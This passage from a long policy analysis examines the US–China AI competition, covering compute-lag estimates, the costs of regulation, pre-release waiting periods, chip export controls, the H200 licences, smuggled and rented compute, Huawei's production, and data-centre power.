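Better algorithms account for much of the difference. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, the length of task a model could complete rose roughly in a straight line with its training compute, and the relationship was the same in both families. This supports estimating a model's ability from its training compute. The paper also estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level by a factor of about 3.5 each year.

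A follower benefits from better training methods because it uses this year's methods to train its copy of last year's model. If it knows the same methods as the leader, the growth rates of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, and effective compute grows 17.5 times a year. With a 10:1 compute ratio, the predicted lag is then ln(10)/ln(17.5) years, or just under ten months.

Two other things could explain the remaining three months. One is copying, through distillation or theft. The other is how each country's compute is divided among companies. American compute is spread over several frontier developers and many other firms, and much of it runs existing models for customers. If the best Chinese developer has a larger share of its country's chips than the best American developer has, the compute ratio between the two companies is smaller than the ratio between the countries.

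Copying and better methods seem to matter more than how compute is divided. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, used about a sixteenth of the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5. On compute alone, it should have been more than a year and a half behind. But it scored only slightly lower on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index than OpenAI's o3, which came out less than seven months earlier.

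The formula fails between American companies too. xAI's Grok 4 used about seven and a half times as much compute as GPT-5, so the formula predicts that it should have been about 15 months ahead. It scored 147 on the index, and GPT-5 scored 150 a month later. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for both models speculative, but the prediction would be wrong even if those figures were off by a large amount.

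The figures in the table are therefore better read as upper limits for the effect on the best models. If the formula overstates the effect of a smaller compute ratio as much as it overstates the lag, a fall from 10:1 to 2:1 would shorten the lead in models by about five months instead of twelve. The leader would also lose much of its advantage in running many copies of a model at once, which an index of the best models does not measure.

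### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only money. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a Strange Loop Canon blog post replying to Astral Codex Ten, argues that a rule's indirect costs are larger than its direct ones. Its example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in the legal department. The post says they slow the company by far more than 2.5%, because engineers have to wait for approvals and change plans.

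Scott Alexander, who wrote the original essay, replied on Strange Loop Canon that he had already allowed for this. He put the tests themselves at about 0.1% of training costs, then raised that figure tenfold after people at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be complexity, personnel and delay. Neither side has measured the burden. Alexander's figure rests on a few conversations, and the Facebook example doesn't include an estimate of the slowdown.

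The objection matters more if a rule slows a company's work, because the delay then grows. A one-off 2.5% increase in costs leaves a developer about six days behind for good, while working 2.5% more slowly puts it another nine days behind every year. With a 10% slowdown, it would lose more than a month a year, or six months over five years. Supporters of a rule should therefore have to show both that it is cheap and that it doesn't interfere with daily research.

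Another omission is the effect on staff. A post on the blog Strange Loop Canon expresses doubt that the most gifted young researchers want to work under more compliance. A reader replied that nearly all the strong researchers he knew wanted to build AI with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He has an interest in saying so, and people who admire a company's voluntary promises may still dislike filling in forms for a regulator. But these sources offer no good evidence of researchers leaving in large numbers.

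Legal uncertainty can slow a company more than compliance does. A company that cannot tell whether a rule covers its product may wait for a court to decide, even if the test the rule requires takes only a week. The formula also leaves out customers. A rule that makes hospitals afraid to use AI may slow adoption for years without raising the cost of training. Strange Loop Canon adds that rules tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after 2001.

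Some of the omissions work in the other direction. Abiri cites the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde, who argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can push firms into innovations that repay the cost. He also cites a 2017 review that found such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. In AI, a duty to protect model weights could lengthen the lead by making theft harder.

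### Waiting periods

The formula does not work for rules that impose a fixed wait, because spending more money does not shorten the wait. A rule that a model must wait 30 days before release delays it by at most 30 days, and by less if the developer would have spent part of that time on its own tests. During the wait, researchers can use the model inside the company and start on the next one, so the delays do not add up over successive releases. After ten releases, the company's products are still no more than 30 days late.

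Making an AI company's researchers wait before they use a new model also delays the next one, because AI companies use their models to build better ones. Dario Amodei proposes such a wait for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. His essay suggests 60 to 90 days at first, as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

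Häggström, who considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, supposes that six more generations of models will come before AI that nobody can stop. Six such waits total 84 days. He says this assumes no progress during the waits, which overstates the delay because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days delays research by w(1 − 1/s) days. With s at 1.5, a 14-day wait delays it by just under five days, and six waits by 28.

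The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a much more detailed model and got results of a similar size. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports these median delays, which come from wide ranges:

| Policy | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before research use | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
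| 60 to 90-day wait before research use | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

In this model, the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, an assumption that Lifland calls generous. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would be at least half of the average American lead. The lead would shrink by less than that if Chinese developers waited just as long or depended heavily on copying American models.

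The time lost to a waiting period depends on how much research AI does. Researchers lose almost nothing by waiting for a model that barely helps them, but if the model makes them ten times as fast, a 14-day wait sets them back 12.6 days. The same waiting period therefore sets research back further as AI takes over more of it, which is when the people who expect a finish line think each month matters most.

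A company can also announce a long delay that has little effect. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland's model estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although he thinks that is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continued during the six weeks, so it lost little of the progress that would have gone into the new model.

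AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies should use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for AI research. Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, so unless China adopted the same rule, American researchers would be working with weaker models than their Chinese competitors.

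## Chips: export controls and licensed sales

The United States has its widest lead in compute, and export controls affect compute more directly than any other policy does. The controls have also been in place for four years, long enough to compare the arguments about them with what chip factories, smugglers and officials in Beijing have done.

### Limits on chips, machines and memory

An AI chip consists mainly of a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and several adjacent stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's parameters and feed them to the die. American rules restrict finished chips, the machines that make logic dies, and HBM.

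The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limits exports of finished chips according to their total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. An H100 scores about 15,800. A company needs a licence to sell a Chinese customer a chip above the threshold. The rule covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

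The performance limit on each chip makes compute expensive in China but not unavailable, because it does not limit how many chips a customer buys. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the threshold, and Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of them before Washington required a licence for that chip too. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), those H20s came to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or some $80,000 per H100-equivalent, though they were worth more than that suggests for running models because the H20 kept fast memory. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had orders in October 2026 for more than 3 million of a newer compliant chip, the RTX Pro 5500, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

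The controls on chipmaking machines matter more for what China can build itself. Factories print circuits on silicon with light, and China cannot buy the most advanced machines for this, which use extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use an older generation and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

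High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. Manufacturers stack memory dies and wire the stack to the logic die through thousands of tiny connections, which few companies can do well. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Those stacks would be enough for Huawei, the country's main designer of AI chips, to build one to two million of its Ascend chips, but Epoch AI expects the supply to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

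The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has already changed Huawei's designs. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions. One uses slower, more plentiful memory and processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little traffic to and from memory. The other uses HBM and generates the answer, which requires reading the model's parameters from memory again and again.

### Four years of changes

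Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from an American law firm, describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts". The main steps were these:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits and wider scope |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM |
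| January 2025 | Biden's Diffusion Rule, which caps chip imports for most countries |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 |
| May 2025 | Trump's officials say they will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Washington lifts the H20 restriction, and Beijing then restricts imports |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to review H200 applications one by one, with a cap on the total |
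| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that rent much compute to Chinese companies |

The Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious attempt to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each country in the rule's middle tier, such as Switzerland or Saudi Arabia, could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s (790 million TPP) between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice that if it adopted American controls. Industry and allied governments protested, and BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

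### How much Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. It worked this out from the memory that Huawei can get:

- 750,000 chips with slower memory that Chinese firms can supply
- 430,000 older Ascend 910Cs, with what remains of the foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 new chips with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 new chips with newly smuggled HBM

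Epoch AI then used each chip's total processing performance (TPP) to convert the chip counts into H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips come to 880,000 and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million, so Huawei will make less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or at most 6% within Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar result a year earlier with a cruder method. It assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which it considered very generous, and still estimated Huawei's computing power at only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Neither estimate covers all Chinese production, because Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others also make AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that these other companies take a quarter of CXMT's HBM this year and a growing share later.

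Epoch AI's forecasts after 2026 depend on how fast China's memory makers expand:

| Scenario | Huawei's output, in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, with optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

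The smuggling scenario would require more than $40 billion worth of memory, which Epoch AI considers implausible. The 2030 row overstates Huawei's position relative to Nvidia because it is based on the assumption that Nvidia does not grow after 2028.

The reason for Huawei's weakness also changes over these years. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026, and its chips would do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, giving it nearly 200 times as much total computing. By 2028 Nvidia would have only 11 times as much memory, but its chips would do nine times as much computing per gigabyte, so the gap would still be about 100 times. HBM controls therefore account for most of the gap now, and the controls on machines will account for more of it later.

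Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice than their ratings suggest. Huawei's software is years less mature than Nvidia's, and DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Huawei is strongest at connecting chips. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year, while a standard Nvidia rack connects 72, but it has not published the network speeds needed to judge how well such a system works. Huawei would also compare better with Nvidia on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, reaching 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028 using only Chinese HBM.

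### Smuggled chips and rented ones

China has more compute than its factories and legal imports can account for. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, based on analysis of both the supply and demand sides of the trade.

Epoch AI's final figure for chips smuggled into China combines two estimates, with more weight on the first. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China. These came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of them from a single case in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. Epoch AI discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, and got about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips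 inside China by how many each one probably sells, and got about 700,000.

The two estimates agree reasonably well, but the first depends on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. In separate evidence from trade records, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference of about $3 billion.

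Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a newer chip than the H200. Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the rented total at about 670,000 H100-equivalents, with a wide range, which is nearly equal to the median estimate for smuggling. Together the two would make up about half of the 2.7 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted for China, including rented capacity.

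The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS (2026) said its purpose was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China. That is about 760 H100s, and Tencent's Japanese contract is more than 20 times as large. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer across linked sites. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

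Moonshot reportedly fears losing overseas compute, which suggests that the rule could matter more than anything else BIS has done since 2022 if BIS enforces it. But it is too early to know how many licences BIS will grant, and a Chinese company could still rent compute through a customer that hides its ownership.

### The H200 licences

In November 2025 Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of Blackwell, its newest design at the time. A month later, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he allowed sales of the H200. The H200 was the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, and almost six times as powerful as the H20.

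In January 2026, BIS published its terms for H200 sales to China. It would consider each application individually, and total sales could not exceed half of what American customers had bought. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that this allowed about 890,000 chips, including similar ones from AMD. Nvidia also had to bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States and pay a 25% tariff before sending them on to China. This gave the government a share of the revenue without an export tax, which the US Constitution forbids.

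Officials approved nearly as many chips as the cap allowed. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) and *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (Reuters, 2026) report that from December 2025 through May 2026 companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips and BIS approved more than 879,000. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Mast said some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling.

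The records mark these chips "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the number delivered so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By then the obstacle was Chinese government policy. Officials had told companies that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips to run their models.

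ByteDance and Tencent received some of the licensed Nvidia H200s. But most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

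On 17 November Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as chief executive days earlier, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had none in its forecast. She gave no reason. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be $4,000 each for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of the price of an H200, so Nvidia must have booked most of the Hong Kong stock in another quarter or not yet sold it.

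### What the sales would have changed

An H200 has the same logic die as an H100 but more and faster memory, so it counts as about one H100-equivalent. If AMD's chips count the same way, full delivery of the 879,000 approved chips would have supplied about 880,000 H100-equivalents, as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. The approved chips are also easier to use and better for training than Huawei's.

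IAPS estimates a larger effect, with sales at the cap raising China's processing power by over 250% relative to its projected baseline for 2026. This implies that China would gain only about 350,000 H100-equivalents that year without the sales, less than half of what Epoch AI expects from Huawei alone. The sales would probably come closer to doubling China's new compute. IAPS's figures for single companies are more reliable because they do not depend on the baseline. DeepSeek would match the Colossus 2 data centre as it stood in March 2026 if it had 280,000 H200s, and could in theory serve over 800 million users a month with 100,000. IAPS also argues that BIS could not keep the chips from the Chinese military, which has issued dozens of tenders for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

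The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute made in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would shrink that advantage to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The result depends on how many chips Chinese companies want and on whether American companies use the fast low-precision arithmetic that only newer chips offer. IFP also calculated that Chinese developers could build training clusters as powerful as the best American ones for about 50% more money, which the state could partly cover.

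IFP wrote up its estimates the day before Trump's decision became public and wrongly assumed that Beijing would let companies buy as many H200s as they wanted. The estimates still show what would happen if Beijing changed its mind and Washington dropped the cap.

Sales to China may also reduce the supply for American buyers, because H200s and newer chips compete for the same HBM, factory capacity and packaging. IFP did not estimate the size of this effect, but the parts in each chip allow a rough estimate. An H200 uses one logic die and six stacks of HBM, and a Blackwell chip uses two dies and eight stacks. By die count, the 879,000 approved chips displace about 440,000 Blackwells, or 7% of the chips Nvidia will make in 2026. By stack count, they displace 660,000, or 11%, but that figure is too high because newer stacks hold more. American buyers lose supply only if the factories have no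 spare capacity. In that case, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are the worst result for both countries, since nobody is using them.

### The case for selling

Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, have a serious argument for selling to China. They say a ban on Nvidia's chips is the best protection from competition Huawei could have. Chinese companies that would have bought Nvidia chips have to buy Huawei's Ascend chips instead. Their money pays for Huawei's next design, and their engineers find the faults in its software. Nvidia became dominant the same way, as developers pushed its chips to the limit and reported what broke.

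Epoch AI, whose production estimates support the case for the controls, thinks this could happen in China too. Chinese developers are short of compute, so they have a strong reason to get the most from every chip. Many publish their models and may share details of their designs with Huawei more readily than American companies do with Nvidia. Huawei's newest Ascend chip may already match Nvidia's B300 on memory speed per dollar. If Huawei's software improves enough, the company could sell the whole system abroad, and the controls would have helped create the competitor the United States feared.

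The controls also cost American companies money that could pay for research. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule on rented compute could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Customers in Malaysia or Thailand who cannot promise to keep Chinese companies off their servers might buy from other suppliers. Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Each new restriction also gives Beijing more reason to think it cannot rely on American suppliers and should subsidise its own.

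The production data are strong evidence against the claim about a protected market, at least for the next two or three years. Protection helps a company that could make more if it had more customers, but Huawei already has more customers than chips and lacks HBM. An Nvidia chip sold in China in 2026 therefore adds to the country's compute and displaces very few of Huawei's Ascend chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, AsiaOne reports. Buyers would not pay that much if Huawei could meet their needs.

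The H200 episode also comes closest to testing whether American sales would slow China's drive for self-reliance. Washington offered the chips, and Beijing refused most of them. It had done the same in 2025 with two reduced-performance chips, the H20 and the RTX 6000D. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia. Beijing was already protecting Huawei's market, and it continued to do so after Washington lifted the ban.

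Supporters of sales can reply that this test came too late, because the bans had already convinced Beijing not to depend on Nvidia. They may be right. China had recognised its weakness in high-end chips by 2017, but nobody knows how hard it would have pushed to fix this if Nvidia had remained free to sell. The reply is a good argument against the 2022 decision but a weaker one for selling now, because Beijing would still want to avoid depending on Nvidia.

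The evidence on revenue is mixed. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its last quarter, and Kress said that orders for newer chips would keep overall revenue from falling. Nvidia loses little revenue from losing a Chinese customer while it can sell everything it makes, but it would lose more if the global shortage ended. Jefferies' larger figure concerns a rule that also affects customers outside China.

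The strongest argument for selling chips to China is about software. Huawei's software improves with use whether or not it can make more chips, and by 2028 memory will limit Huawei less than it does now. The case for selling is therefore stronger for 2029 than for 2026. A government could allow sales of Nvidia's chips to keep Chinese developers on American software, while strictly controlling chipmaking machines and HBM to keep Huawei from making enough chips to replace Nvidia's. That would give up part of the compute advantage now for some influence over Chinese developers later. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on whether AI competition will soon reach a decisive point.

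### The controls and the five questions

Export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking machines restrict scarce goods. So does the ban on Nvidia's best chips, as their high prices in China show. China bears nearly all the burden, although Nvidia loses sales and countries such as Malaysia and Singapore have to apply for licences because of a rivalry they are not part of.

The effect in months depends on how much compute is at stake. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year and a Chinese total of 2.7 million H100-equivalents, the changes to the lead are roughly these:

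| Change | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| China receives 100,000 H200s, about what ten buyers with 10,000 each would have | 3 to 8 days shorter |
| China receives all 879,000 approved chips | 1 to 2 months shorter |
| China had never had smuggled or rented chips | 2 to 5 months longer |
| Unlimited H200 sales cut the American advantage from 21 times to 4 times | 5 to 12 months shorter |

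The higher figure in each row counts compute alone. The lower one scales it down to match the measured lag of Chinese models, seven months instead of 17. The last row uses the mildest of IFP's estimates for older arithmetic. It applies only if sales went on long enough for the countries' total compute, not just one year's chips, to reach that ratio. All the figures leave out the advantage of running more copies of a model.

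By this estimate, the licences that caused so much argument in 2026 hardly changed the lead, because so few chips arrived. Unlimited sales could have removed most of it. The leaks amounted to a good part of the present lead, so enforcement and the rule on rented compute matter at least as much as where BIS sets the performance threshold.

How long the effect lasts depends on the controls on machines and HBM. Without those controls, Huawei could expand as fast as SMIC and CXMT could buy equipment, and a ban on Nvidia's chips would mostly transfer sales to Huawei. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that with the controls in place, the shortage will last until about 2030. Huawei plans to get around the machine controls by stacking layers of logic, which it calls LogicFolding, so that it can fit the same number of transistors into a chip with less advanced machines. The first Ascend built this way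 is due in 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic in 2028.

It is hard to know what China would have imported without the controls. The H200 is an exception, because in 2026 Beijing kept most of the chips out even after Washington allowed their sale. There is no such evidence for Blackwell and later chips. Beijing might block those too, or it might admit enough for training and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei, as it planned to do with the H200. In the second case, an American ban would still keep China from getting the chips that matter most for frontier models.

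## Electricity, data centres and tariffs

AI chips add to a country's computing power only once they are in a data centre with enough electricity and cooling to run them. Most of the world's AI chips go to the United States, but China is well ahead in electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) puts China's output in 2025 at 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours, 2.4 times the American figure. China aims to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, more than the European Union has in total. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI calls the difference between the two countries the "electron gap" and warns that the United States will lose its advantage in AI if the gap persists. Elon Musk predicts that China will overtake everyone in computing power, partly for the same reason.

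These warnings are right only if a lack of power holds up American data centres that already have chips and money.

### What a data centre waits for

A data centre developer needs land, permits, financing, a connection to the grid and neighbours who do not block the project. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) identifies the connection as a bigger obstacle than any shortage of power plants. Before a grid operator connects a large project, it simulates the network at peak demand with the project attached. If a line or transformer would overload, the operator works out which upgrades are needed and what they cost. If the developer goes ahead, the utility builds them. New power plants go through a similar queue, where the median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023.

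Grid operators study connection requests in the order they arrive and charge very little, so developers submit many for projects they may never build. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. A withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of later projects, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now pay for.

Others think that generation will soon be short too. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that American data centres will add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW by 2030, while the grid gains only about 15 GW a year of capacity that operators can count on at peak demand. It estimates that the grid's spare capacity will turn negative by 2027. The reliability body NERC expects summer peak demand in North America to rise by more than 224 GW in ten years, according to Fortune (2026), after a quarter of a century in which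 utilities had little reason to build. Equipment such as transformers is also slow to arrive, so a utility may promise a site 500 megawatts (MW) for 2027 and later delay it to 2029.

Developers have got around much of this by generating their own power. When xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. They say the backlog at the big turbine makers was far easier to overcome than many had feared because companies bought engines and fuel cells from other suppliers. On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but the chips cost far more than either. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the first cluster at Colossus 2 in Tennessee cost $9.1 billion for 239 MW, or $38 million per megawatt.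 At that price, paying extra for a generator can cost a developer less than leaving chips idle.

### How many American projects are late

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing the research firm Sightline Climate, that only 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW of American data centres due that year were under construction. Other outlets soon reported that half of the year's data centres faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, answered that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Their forecast for the end of 2026 had changed over six months by about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for rented sites. Most of the cancelled projects had no equipment on order and no agreement with a utility.

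Ontiveros and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells these forecasts, and its rivals disagree. SynMax, which sells estimates based on satellite images, expects 14 to 16 GW in 2026, compared with the 21 GW that Ontiveros and colleagues forecast. Goldman Sachs predicted that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity would come online, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). That is less serious than it sounds because so many plans exist only on paper. In Texas, large customers had requested more than 410 GW by April, nearly five times the state's record demand.

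Some well-funded projects do get delayed, and Oracle's campus in New Mexico is the best-documented case. Oracle and the developer STACK planned two groups of gas turbines, each emitting just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter permits apply. State officials calculated that one group could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388, and scheduled a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which emit much less but need the same gas. The state land office had already refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land. In May federal regulators opened a full review because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. The campus was originally due to operate by the end of 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029.

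Other delays had nothing to do with government. The developer of a site in New Jersey planned to finish its first 50 MW in four months but took ten or eleven, because suppliers delivered late and installing the cooling equipment took longer than putting up the building.

Chips have limited the largest companies more than electricity has. SemiAnalysis found that these companies would spend more if factories could make enough advanced processors and memory. Researchers at Epoch AI, whose estimates appear in *AI energy use*, also argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people think. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) concludes that the grid problem is real but local. It is likely to get worse as spare capacity runs out.

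### Why China's electricity has not become compute

If electricity decided which country had the most compute, China would be ahead. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a good test of this because the region has plentiful power and the site is probably one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its computing power from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on and around each building, because the heat a building can shed limits the power its computers can use. They excluded one zone with too few cooling towers for AI chips, which left four buildings with room for 286 MW of computers. Partly from blurred fan blades and water vapour above the towers, they judged that three of the four were running.

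Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were available when each building at the Horinger site opened. It estimates that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate, and eight times as much as the top of the interval. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, two years before Horinger reached that size, and the record has since doubled every seven months. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

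Horinger also uses a lot of electricity for its computing power. Its 170 MW of computers come to 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.9 at the first Colossus 2 cluster. If all of the roughly 2.7 million H100-equivalents available to China drew as much power as Horinger's, they would need under 6 GW, about 2% of the generating capacity that China plans to add each year. Even allowing for solar and wind farms that run well below their rated capacity, China has plenty of power to spare but lacks chips, as expected given the limits on Huawei's production.

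The Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a newer 1 GW data centre for Chinese chips only and has switched on part of it, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Huawei will make in 2026. Z.ai may therefore wait longer for chips than it did for power. OpenAI's argument about an electron gap fits the 2030s better than 2026, because China probably won't be able to make chips in large numbers before 2030. Once it can, its surplus power will let it run inefficient chips at a scale that American grids would struggle to match.

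### What each government measure would add

America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of the country's GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A policy adds compute only if it leads to clusters that these companies would not otherwise have built, or would have built later.

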